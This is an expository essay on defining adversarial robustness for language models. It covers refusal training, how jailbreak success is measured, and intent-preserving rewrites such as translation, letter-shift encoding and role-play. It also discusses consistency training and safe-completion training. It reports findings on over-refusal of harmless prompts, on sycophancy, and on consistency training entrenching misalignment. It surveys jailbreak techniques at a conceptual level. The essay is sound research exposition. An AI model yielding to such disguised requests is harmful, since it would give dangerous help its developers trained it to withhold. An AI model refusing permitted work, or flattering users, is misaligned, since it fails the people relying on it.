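# Intent preservation as a definition of adversarial robustness for language models

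## Adversarial robustness before and after language models

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Much of the theory comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture a label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Attention has since shifted to large language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large amounts of it, and which companies turn into chat assistants. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label. Failure is harder to define for a chat assistant, but one familiar kind is refusing a harmful request in one wording and granting it in another.

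### How a chat model learns to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further, usually in three stages.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with good responses and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each successive word of the good response more probable. To teach refusal, they mix in harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal (refusing requests that a model should answer), cites earlier experiments in which making about 5% of the training data such examples was often enough to get safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. Published recipes use a similar share. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with openly released training data,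 lists 89,642 safety examples among the 2,268,468 used to fine-tune its smaller reasoning model, just under 4%.

Preference tuning comes next. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, takes its pairs for harmful prompts from the model's own output, with a refusal as the better response and an unsafe answer as the worse. The researchers also added short harmless requests to the fine-tuning data, built on the same frames as the harmful ones ("Write...", "Explain..."). Without them, the safety data would have paired short requests almost only with refusals, and a model could have scored well by refusing anything short and imperative, without understanding what the user wanted.

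The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models at this stage to either answer a prompt in full or refuse it outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The resulting behavior was brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered in full when a request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge was phrased as an engineering calculation, but refused when the same details were requested more bluntly. For GPT-5, the company changed the score to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a general answer without the dangerous details can score higher than a bare refusal. For models trained this way, knowing whether the model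 answered or refused is no longer enough to determine whether it "behaved the same" on two prompts.

Refusal training works fairly well on plainly worded requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of a small Olmo 3 model on SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests. Before any refusal training, the model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 3.0% for the version that answers directly and 8.9% for the version that reasons at length first. Preference tuning raised both rates, and after reinforcement learning they were 3.9% and 7.6%. Three large commercial models scored between 3.4% and 5.5% on the same requests.

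### Jailbreaks, judges and attack success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the idea a form that makes it countable. Take a harmful request P in plain wording, the original prompt. A jailbreak is a transformation τ that turns P into a new prompt τ(P), and the model L responds to the new prompt. A judge J then looks at the response and returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. The judge can be a person, a crude search for telltale phrases or, most often now, another language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which the judge returns 1:

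ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ J( L(τ(Pᵢ)) ; Pᵢ )

Judges make errors, which distort the rate. More fundamentally, the formula has the judge compare the response with the original prompt, Pᵢ, rather than with the rewritten prompt the model received. Reporting an attack success rate therefore assumes that the rewritten prompt still asks for what the original did.

The rate also depends heavily on how researchers combine the results of different attempts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful prompts to eight models with downloadable weights, first plainly and then under eleven known attacks. Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Latif and colleagues, by contrast, reworded harmful requests in 20 styles and reported the most effective style for each model. By this measure, the share of requests granted by one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B,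 rose from 13.1% to 91.5%.

These results are compatible. The MLCommons figure is an average over attacks and models. It includes three models that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, perhaps because they could not interpret the transformed prompts or detected that they resembled jailbreaks. The 91.5% is the worst case for one weak model. Neither figure can be used to predict how often a deployed assistant will misbehave with ordinary users. But the worst case matters to someone who can keep rewording a request, and it is also what the older theory of robustness dealt with.

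### The definition from image classifiers

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that one could take a picture that a classifier labelled correctly, alter its pixels so slightly that a person would typically see no difference, and get a different label. The usual definition of robustness grew out of that finding. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, y its true label and f the classifier. Let δ be a change added to the pixels and ε a small number. The classifier is robust at x if

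f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. A common choice is to let the size be the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε at 8/255, a typical setting, no pixel value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the definition more generally and turned it into a training goal. They write S for the perturbation set, the set of all changes the attacker may make, and θ for the weights of the network. L is here the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the true label. The goal is then

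min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker searches S for the change that most increases the loss on a given image (the "max"). The E averages that loss over ordinary images and their labels, and the trainer looks for weights that make the average as small as possible (the "min"). The definition therefore considers the worst change to each image but averages over images. It is attractive because it offers a guarantee. If the loss on an image stays small even at the worst change in S, nothing in S can fool the network on that image. In practice, one can only search for the worst change. Against the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their best network for handwritten digits was still more than 89% accurate.

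All of this depends on what goes into S, which researchers fill with small pixel changes for a practical reason. Counting f(x + δ) as an error requires knowing the right label for x + δ, an image nobody has labelled. If the altered image is almost identical to a labelled picture of a cat, it is still a picture of a cat, so the old label carries over. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this "label propagation" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The inference fails for larger changes, because enough altered pixels will turn the cat into a dog, and a classifier that then answers "dog" is correct. Researchers wanted S to contain every change that preserves the true label, but they could not compute that, so they used small changes instead.

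Gilmer and colleagues criticized the substitution. They recalled that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant it as a toy problem whose solution would, they hoped, carry over to harder ones, and saw little sign that it had. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a large change under the usual measures. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit network of Mądry and colleagues by altering only the background pixels, which left the digit perfectly readable. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries. These findings don't contradict the original result, because the altered images lay far outside S, but they show that S covered only a small part of the changes that preserve an image's label.

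Gilmer and colleagues proposed starting from the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. They sorted attackers by which inputs each could submit. The most restricted attacker is given an image and may change it only in ways no human could detect. They looked for a real system facing that threat and found no compelling case. A less restricted attacker may make any change that preserves the content. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers will tolerate that as long as they can follow the fight. The least restricted attacker may submit any input.

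A person trying to jailbreak a chat model is much more like the pirate than like the attacker who makes invisible changes to pixels. The rewritten prompt only has to get an answer that serves the same purpose, even if it looks nothing like the original prompt.

### Why small distance fails for text

Distance can also be measured between texts, for example by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sentence into another. But a rule that requires the same answer whenever this distance is small would fail for language models. Adding two letters to "Which foods are safe for dogs?" gives "Which foods are unsafe for dogs?", and the rule would require the same answer to both, even though a correct answer to the first is dangerously wrong for the second. The rule also wouldn't cover a Japanese translation of the original question, which has the same correct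 answer but shares no characters with the English.

With images, a small distance was at least enough to show that the label had not changed. This doesn't hold for text, where even the smallest possible edit can add a "not", so a tighter limit on distance won't fix the definition.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, notes that the image framework is hard to transfer because text comes in discrete units, but still bases a measure of robustness on small changes to the input. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) drops distance and instead allows changes to a question that preserve its answer and the way to solve it. That works where a question has one right answer, but a request for harmful help doesn't have one. For such requests, the model should ideally be consistent in whether and how far it helps, and a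 natural proposal is that this should depend on the intent, meaning what the asker wants the answer for, as far as the request and its setting show it. The wording, language, code or framing is then only the surface form, and an intent-preserving rewrite changes the surface form without changing the intent.

Four kinds of rewrite come up again and again in the research. Here is the question about dogs in each of them.

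| Surface form | The request |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | Which foods are safe for dogs? |
| Paraphrase | What can I feed my dog without doing it any harm? |
| Translation (Japanese) | 犬に与えても安全な食べ物は何ですか？ |
| Encoding (each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet) | Juvpu sbbqf ner fnsr sbe qbtf? |
| Role-play | You are a vet on a radio phone-in. A caller asks which foods are safe for dogs. What do you say? |

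Most people would agree that the same dog owner could have typed any of these, but some cases are clearer than others. The translation keeps nearly everything except the language. The encoded version keeps the content, but an ordinary dog owner would have no reason to write it, so the model can infer something about the asker from the form. The role-play might come from a scriptwriter who wants a believable vet and has no dog. These differences matter little when the subject is dog food, because the same answer will do for everybody, but they matter much more when a model should grant a request to some people and refuse it to others.

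A new rule therefore has to replace the small distance. It must specify which inputs belong in the perturbation set and what the model has to keep constant across them. There are three candidates. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, want safety behaviour to depend on "the underlying intent rather than surface form". On that view, the set contains every intent-preserving rewrite, and robustness is invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same way for every rewrite. This is close to the rule Gilmer and colleagues applied to the pirate.

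Others would drop the comparison with an original. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no meaningful bound on jailbreaks exists, because a harmful output should never occur, whatever the input. A robust model would then produce no harmful output for any prompt. On the remaining view, neither the request nor the output is enough to judge whether a model responded correctly, because the right response also depends on who is asking and in what setting. A model that treated every setting alike would get some of them wrong.

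## The view that robustness means the same behaviour for the same intent

The intent-based definition is the closest of the three candidates to the one used for image classifiers. It keeps the perturbation set and changes only the rule for what belongs in it. Wang and colleagues offer a notation that states this rule precisely enough to debate.

### The definition in symbols

Let z be an intent, for example finding out what a dog can safely eat. It is latent because the model receives only a prompt that expresses it. Let c be a surface form, such as plain English, Japanese or role-play. (Wang and colleagues call c a "context", meaning the way someone expresses a request, not the situation they are in.) A rendering function g combines z and c into a prompt, s = g(z, c). If z is the question about dogs and c is Japanese, g(z, c) is the Japanese sentence in the table above.

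The model appears as a policy, π_θ(y | s), which gives the probability of each possible response y to the prompt s. As before, θ stands for the model's weights. A reward r scores each response, and the risk in form c is the average reward with its sign reversed:

R_c(θ) = E_z E_y [ −r(g(z, c), y, c) ]

The inner average is over the responses the model might give, and the outer average is over intents. R_c measures how badly the model does when every request arrives in form c. The aim is a policy whose risk does not depend on c.

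Equal averages can hide a lot, though. Imagine a model that refuses to help with fraud but helps with burglary when the request is in English, and does the reverse in Japanese. Its risk is the same in both languages, yet for both intents its behaviour changes with the language. To match the verbal idea, the condition has to hold for each intent separately:

B(g(z, c)) = B(g(z, c′)) for every intent z and all surface forms c and c′

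where B(s) is the model's behaviour on prompt s. Wang and colleagues do count by intent when they test models. They report group-level accuracy, the share of intents for which a model behaves correctly on every tested surface form. On one of their safety sets, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved correctly on 84.2% of individual prompts but on every version of only 18.3% of intents.

Other researchers split prompts in nearly the same way. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), a paper on detecting disguised jailbreaks, separates a prompt into a goal and a framing. It treats the model as choosing whether to comply or refuse by comparing weighted payoffs with a threshold. Changing the framing changes the weights but not the payoffs, so the model may comply with a goal under one framing and refuse it under another.

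### Which behaviour has to stay the same

The symbol B does not specify what counts as the same behaviour. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) allow it to mean the same wording, meaning, final answer or probabilities over responses.

The same behaviour should not require identical wording, because a model's wording can vary even when the prompt does not. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent DeepSeek-V3 each of 370 harmful requests five times, on the setting that makes output most predictable. The wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but the judge's verdict on whether the response was unsafe did not change for any request.

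Identical wording would also be wrong when a prompt is translated, since a question in Japanese should normally get an answer in Japanese. The appropriate property is what mathematicians call equivariance, which means that when the input changes in a certain way, the output changes in a matching way. Something more abstract than the text should stay constant.

Most safety studies define the same behaviour as the same decision to help or refuse. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, for instance, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) want a disguised harmful request to get the refusal that the direct request would get. This is a sensible level at which to define behaviour, because refusal training mostly teaches that decision and a judge can recognise it in any language.

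Refusal is also a coarse measure of behaviour. It doesn't account for the partial answers that GPT-5's training rewards. A model may also agree to answer an encoded question and then produce a garbled reply that helps nobody. A better standard would be equal usefulness to the asker. Wang and colleagues' formula allows this, because r can take any value, but usefulness is harder to judge than refusal. Zhou, Yao and colleagues compromise by asking their judge both whether each response declines and whether it contains harmful content that someone could use.

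### What "same intent" has to satisfy

The definition also needs a way to sort prompts into classes, one per intent. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines a model's confidence in its answers over classes of equivalent prompts rather than individual strings.

A relation sorts things into classes only if it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Reflexivity requires every prompt to have the same intent as itself. Symmetry requires that if the role-play about the vet has the same intent as the plain question about dogs, the plain question also has the same intent as the role-play. Symmetry may not hold, because someone with a dog might well write the role-play, but whoever writes it might not have a dog.

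The third property, transitivity, matters most. It means that if prompt 1 has the same intent as prompt 2, and prompt 2 has the same intent as prompt 3, then prompts 1 and 3 must also share an intent. Whether or not intent is transitive, behaviour is, so a model that behaves the same on prompts 1 and 2, and the same on 2 and 3, must behave the same on 1 and 3. In practice, a series of paraphrases, each faithful to the one before, can drift from a harmless request to a harmful one. The definition then requires the model to behave the same on both requests.

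Ambiguous prompts can make "has the same intent as" non-transitive even without drift. Someone locked out of their own flat might ask "How do I open a lock without the key?", and so might a burglar. Suppose two prompts count as having the same intent whenever a single intent could have produced both. The ambiguous question then matches both "I'm locked out of my flat, how do I get in?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while he's away?" Those two don't match each other, but invariance would require the same behaviour for all three.

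The solution is to define intent by what the request and its setting show. The ambiguous question then gets its own class, because it shows only that the asker wants to open a lock. This makes the definition coherent, but it no longer guarantees the same treatment to a person who adds an honest explanation to a request, because the explanation may move the request into a different class.

### Strict, averaged and worst-case versions

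No existing model satisfies the equation for every intent and every form, so researchers work with weaker versions, such as ones that tolerate small differences. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs, and calls a model approximately invariant if this distance stays small. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) looks for similar stability in guard models, separate programs that score responses for safety. Paraphrasing a response should not change its score.

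Another option is to penalise variation. Wang and colleagues begin with an objective of this kind, which adds the variance of the risks to their average:

average of R_c over c + λ · variance of R_c over c

The number λ sets how much consistency counts relative to average performance.

A third option requires the chance of an unsafe answer to stay below some limit in every form of each harmful intent, whether or not the model behaves consistently across forms. Of the options, this is the closest to the "max" in Mądry and colleagues' formula. The corresponding test measure is the union rate, the share of intents for which at least one tested form gets an unsafe answer. The worst form has to be found separately for each intent. When Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in five forms, the worst single form was the original English, with 14.9% unsafe answers, but the union rate was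 27.8% because different requests failed in different forms.

The versions can rank models in opposite orders. Here are three invented models, with the number of unsafe answers each gives in 100 attempts at one harmful request.

| Model | Plain | Translation | Role-play | Spread | Worst form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only against role-play | 2 | 2 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Equally leaky everywhere | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
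| Grants everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

By strict invariance or low variance, the last two models are equally good and the first is the worst. The worst-form version ranks the second model best and the model that grants everything worst, because it distinguishes safe from unsafe behaviour, which invariance alone does not.

### The case for the view

If two requests have the same intent, the right behaviour for one is also right for the other. Small distance played this role for images, though less directly. If it is right to refuse a plain request, it is also right to refuse its Japanese translation, so nobody has to work out the correct response to the translation separately.

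The definition also doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. A developer who trains a model against specific jailbreaks has to extend the list whenever someone invents another. The invariance condition already applies to the next one, provided it leaves the intent alone. (A test of the condition is a different matter, since it covers only the rewrites somebody thought to try.)

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) extend this view in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They point out that a model often responds well when asked directly but badly when the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a fictional frame around a harmful request or a user's mistaken opinion on a factual question (giving in to the opinion is known as sycophancy). They argue that some of these problems are better seen as failures of consistency than as failures to find the best response.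 This approach is also practical, because a fixed set of model answers goes out of date when a developer changes its policy on what to refuse, whereas the model's current response to the plain request can serve as an up-to-date training target.

Invariance also applies to harmless requests. Zhou, Yao and colleagues put 250 prompts that a model should answer through the same rewrites. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of the prompts got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one rewrite. A test for harmful output alone would miss these failures, but under invariance they count as much as jailbreaks.

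Finally, the view provides a training signal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, observe that standard training scores one response at a time, which misses some faults. For example, a flattering reply can look reasonable until one sees that the model gave the opposite reply to a user with the opposite opinion. They propose scoring pairs of responses, with 0 if related prompts get suitably related responses and −1 if they don't. They argue that checking whether two responses agree is much easier than writing the right response, so language models can do the checking in bulk.

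Mohri and colleagues prove that making a model more consistent can improve it even when nobody knows the right answers. They call a model coherent if it gives equivalent prompts the same distribution of responses. If the ideal model is coherent, then replacing an existing model with the nearest coherent one gives a model that is at least as close to the ideal, on average over prompts. The more inconsistent the original model, the larger the guaranteed gain. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the replacement could still be further from the ideal on some prompts.

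### Two older relatives

The same requirement appeared in causal inference before anyone applied it to jailbreaks. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a program f that predicts something from a text X, and a feature Z that should not affect the prediction. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if, outside cases of zero probability,

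f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Veitch and colleagues use Z for the irrelevant feature, which corresponds to the surface form c in Wang and colleagues' notation, not to the intent.

The words "would have existed" matter because English and Japanese prompts differ in more than language, since different people write them about different things. The right comparison is between an English prompt and the one that the same person, wanting the same thing, would have written in Japanese. Ordinary data never contain that second prompt, which is why Veitch and colleagues consider it impossible to check counterfactual invariance from such data. Researchers who test language models create the missing prompt with a translator or a paraphrasing tool and run both prompts, but they have to show that the created prompt is what the asker would have written.

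Veitch and colleagues also show that invariance can discard useful information. One of their examples is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful, without letting the prediction depend on how positive the review is. But an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which makes it more helpful. An invariant predictor has to ignore the part of the text that enthusiasm influenced, even where using it would improve every prediction. A chat model faces a similar trade-off whenever the form of a request is evidence about its purpose.

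The other related idea comes from software testing. Testing a program usually requires knowing the correct output, and often nobody does. Testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen proposed, instead checks a relation between several outputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can run the program on 1.3 and π − 1.3 and check that the outputs match, because sin(x) must equal sin(π − x).

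The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels the mood of a sentence. If the program gives different labels to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", we know something is wrong without having to decide which label is correct. Invariance under intent-preserving rewrites is a relation of this type. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) explicitly defines it as one, separately for each kind of transformation, so a model can pass for paraphrase and fail when someone pads the problem with extra words.

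Software testers have long treated such a relation as a necessary condition for correctness. A violation reveals a fault if the rewrite preserved the intent, but a pass doesn't show that either output is right. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports 561,297 groups of tests on three models, using 36 relations. False alarms remained a major challenge, and the researchers doubt that anyone can eliminate them completely, because language is ambiguous.

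### The model that grants everything

The condition compares behaviour only among prompts with the same intent, so it doesn't require a model to treat different intents differently. A model that refuses everything, including the question about dogs, is perfectly invariant, and so is one that grants every harmful request in every language, code and role-play.

Training can unintentionally lead to models like these. Veitch and colleagues trained a classifier to decide how two sentences relate and penalised it for relying on negation words. When they set the penalty too high, the classifier returned the same label for every input, and its accuracy on the group of examples it handled worst fell to 0. Pres and colleagues expect a similar danger in language models, which might avoid contradicting themselves by becoming uselessly cautious. Consistency training can also strengthen an existing fault.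 In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that it strengthened sycophancy in some models built to misbehave.

Mohri and colleagues' theorem does not protect against a model that grants every request. Such a model is already coherent, so the nearest coherent model is the model itself. The guarantee that the replacement will be no further from the ideal still holds, but it is useless here because the replacement changes nothing.

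### Starting from a reference wording

The usual repair is to add a second condition. The model must behave correctly on a reference wording of each intent, typically the original prompt, and must then behave the same way on every rewrite. With c₀ for the reference form and b*(z) for the correct behaviour, the two conditions are:

B(g(z, c₀)) = b*(z)

B(g(z, c)) = B(g(z, c₀)) for every surface form c

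A model that grants every request fails the first condition. Han and colleagues include this fix in their method by assuming that the model already behaves correctly on a specified prompt in each pair. Irpan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust but doesn't teach new good behaviour.

The model's behaviour on the reference wording should stay fixed while its behaviour on other wordings changes to match. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time in plain wording and 30% of the time as role-play. If both wordings are equally common and distance is measured by squared difference, the nearest coherent model refuses 64% of the time in both. Mohri and colleagues' guarantee holds, since the total squared distance from perfect refusal drops from 0.490 to 0.259. But the plain request now succeeds 36% of the time, up from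 2%.

Wang and colleagues prove that a variance penalty creates the same temptation during training. For a reliable form with risk R_a and a less reliable one with risk R_o, their objective is

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

Raising R_a slightly while R_o stays fixed makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The net effect is to lower the objective once λ exceeds 1/(R_o − R_a), which is about 1.5 in the example, where the risks are 0.02 and 0.70. Above that threshold, training can lower the objective by making the model worse on plain requests without improving it on role-play. They propose treating the reliable form's risk as a constant inside the penalty, so that the penalty can be reduced only by lowering the other form's risk, and they build a training method on this change.

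In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) deal with a version of the problem inside the model. They train a probe, a small network that reads the intent of a request from the model's internal state. One part of the training objective pulls together the probe's readings for the same intent in different styles. A probe that always gave the same reading would satisfy this part perfectly, so a second part pushes the readings for different intents apart.

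The repair has its own limits, because any error on the reference wording spreads to every other wording. Even the large commercial models mentioned earlier granted a few plainly worded harmful requests, and if they were perfectly invariant, they would grant every rewrite of those requests too. They would also refuse every rewrite of a harmless request that they wrongly refused in its reference wording.

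Together, the two conditions amount to correctness on every form. If the model is correct on the reference wording and behaves identically on all the others, then B(g(z, c)) = b*(z) for every form. Logically, a separate invariance condition is therefore unnecessary. Invariance is still very useful in practice, because people need to settle the right behaviour only once per intent, on the wording where that is easiest, and can check the other forms by comparison.

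That advantage requires b* to depend only on z. If the form or setting should change what a model does, but the classes of intent don't distinguish these cases, then no single behaviour is correct for a whole class, and choosing a better reference wording won't change that.

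## The view that robustness means no harmful output, whatever the request

To apply the invariance view, someone has to sort prompts by intent and settle the right behaviour for each class. A definition based on output skips both steps. Let H(y) be 1 if a response y is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The model is robust if

H(y) = 0 for every prompt s and every response y the model might give to s

The condition mentions neither an intent nor an original prompt.

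Rando and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich argue that there is no reason to restrict what a jailbreak attacker may type. Limits on pixel changes made sense for image classifiers, they point out, because the correct label depends on the image, and an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has not found a fault. With jailbreaks, they argue, the safety property doesn't depend on the input, because "harmful generations should never occur". Usable instructions for a bomb are as bad after a strange prompt as after a plain one.

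Rando and colleagues consider this a serious problem for research. Robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they think robustness for language models is harder to define, solve and evaluate.

### What researchers lose without a bound

Small pixel changes were an incomplete test of image classifiers, but a classifier that fails on them is clearly not robust, and a shared limit on the changes let researchers compare defences. Rando and colleagues see no equivalent limit for jailbreaks. An attacker may use role-play, add meaningless strings of characters or write an extremely long prompt. Some attackers also alter the model itself by training it further or deleting some of its weights. Retraining an image classifier until it fails would prove nothing about its robustness, but retraining a language model can work for someone who wants dangerous information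 and doesn't care whether the model is still useful for other purposes.

The lack of a bound also makes the worst attack hard to search for. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker with access to a classifier's weights can calculate which small changes raise the loss fastest. This is harder with text because words are discrete and no formula measures harm. Researchers have used stand-ins for harm, such as the probability that a response opens by agreeing to help, but these searches are inefficient and typically produce gibberish. Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures by hand than programs do.

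That gap may be closing. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, OpenAI describes spending over 700,000 GPU-hours on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. It also describes GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, which is particularly good at human-like strategies. Better searches help defenders too, because developers can't train against a failure that nobody has found.

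A single harmful response shows that a model fails this condition, but testing can't prove that it meets the condition, however many safe responses it gives. The condition is also far stricter than a low failure rate. If each attack has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that 100 attacks all fail is only about 37%. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

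A test also can't be more reliable than the judge that scores the responses. According to Rando and colleagues, many judges count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it's harmless. A defence that screens responses with a filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score and still let through harmful responses that the judge misses.

They also consider the opposite view, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, while a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of innocent-looking questions. Developers also want the model to be useful, and a program that always replies "I can't help with that" would avoid those outputs without being useful.

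### How OpenAI moved from judging requests to judging responses

OpenAI's work on GPT-5 is the best-documented attempt to train a model to something like this standard. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training teaches a model when to refuse without teaching it what makes an output unsafe, so a person who hides a harmful purpose can get the full answer. The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Their remedy, safe-completion training, focuses the model on what its response would enable someone to do.

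The company first rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, a model had to refuse if the prompt too closely resembled a request for advice on committing a crime. The new one depends on "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, if a user asks about the most effective methods of car thieves, the model may give no more than a broad overview of well-known methods.

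Training has two stages. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples in which it reasons about the written policy and chooses between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the product of helpfulness and safety described earlier as the reward. The safety score is lower for more severe violations. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal, so an informative refusal can score well.

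Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. In the first, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept everything else the same. In the second, they compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completions. A reasoning model judged four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic.

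In the controlled experiment, the new training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

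Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts in pairs. Their verdicts were similar:

| Comparison | Training | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe-completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

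The remaining failures were also less serious. Yuan and colleagues tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological weapons and graded how much harm each unsafe response could do. Of o3's unsafe responses, 42.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A yes-or-no count of unsafe responses would not show this improvement.

The controlled experiment is better evidence than the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, because those two models differ in much more than their safety training. It supports the fairly modest conclusion that safe-completions made the model considerably more helpful without making it less safe overall, and made it safer on dual-use prompts. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were less severe. The prompts were a sample of what people had typed, rather than sets of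 rewrites of the same request, so the averages don't show whether the model treats different wordings alike.

The original complaint about o3's answers on pyrotechnics was nevertheless that they were inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues want a constant limit on dangerous detail, one that depends much more on the information requested than on the asker's apparent purpose. Purpose still counts in one case, when a user says outright that they want to blow up a building. The policy then requires the model to refuse even general information that it could give to someone else.

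*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps more of the old approach. It describes a method that adjusts a model's internal state as it responds, making refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### What OpenAI measures now

OpenAI has largely kept the focus on output. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mainly measures safety by the share of responses that were "not unsafe" under company policy. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, GPT-5 Thinking scored 99.5% to 99.9%, depending on the type of harm, and o3 scored 98.5% to 99.5%. Scores this high make it hard to tell whether safe-completions made the model harder to jailbreak, and OpenAI described the two models as generally on par.

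By 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* had a section headed "Safe Completions" and used the "safe completion rate" as its main measure. This rate covers the model's actions as well as its words, which matters because a model that can use other software might do damage and then write a harmless report. In OpenAI's hardest jailbreak test, an attacking model adapts over a conversation and makes n attempts. Astra succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n, so the test applies the "every" in the definition to a finite number of attempts.

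OpenAI still counts refusals too. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyberattack-related jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal rate is a sensible measure when any substantive answer would be dangerous, but for other requests it would penalise the harmless partial answers that safe-completion training encourages.

### Harmful text that reveals no weakness

Suppose someone pastes a harmful text into a prompt and asks the model to repeat it. If the model complies, H(y) = 1 and the output violates the definition, even though the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues raise this case themselves and agree that it reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. They conclude that no clear standard determines which prompts count as valid attacks.

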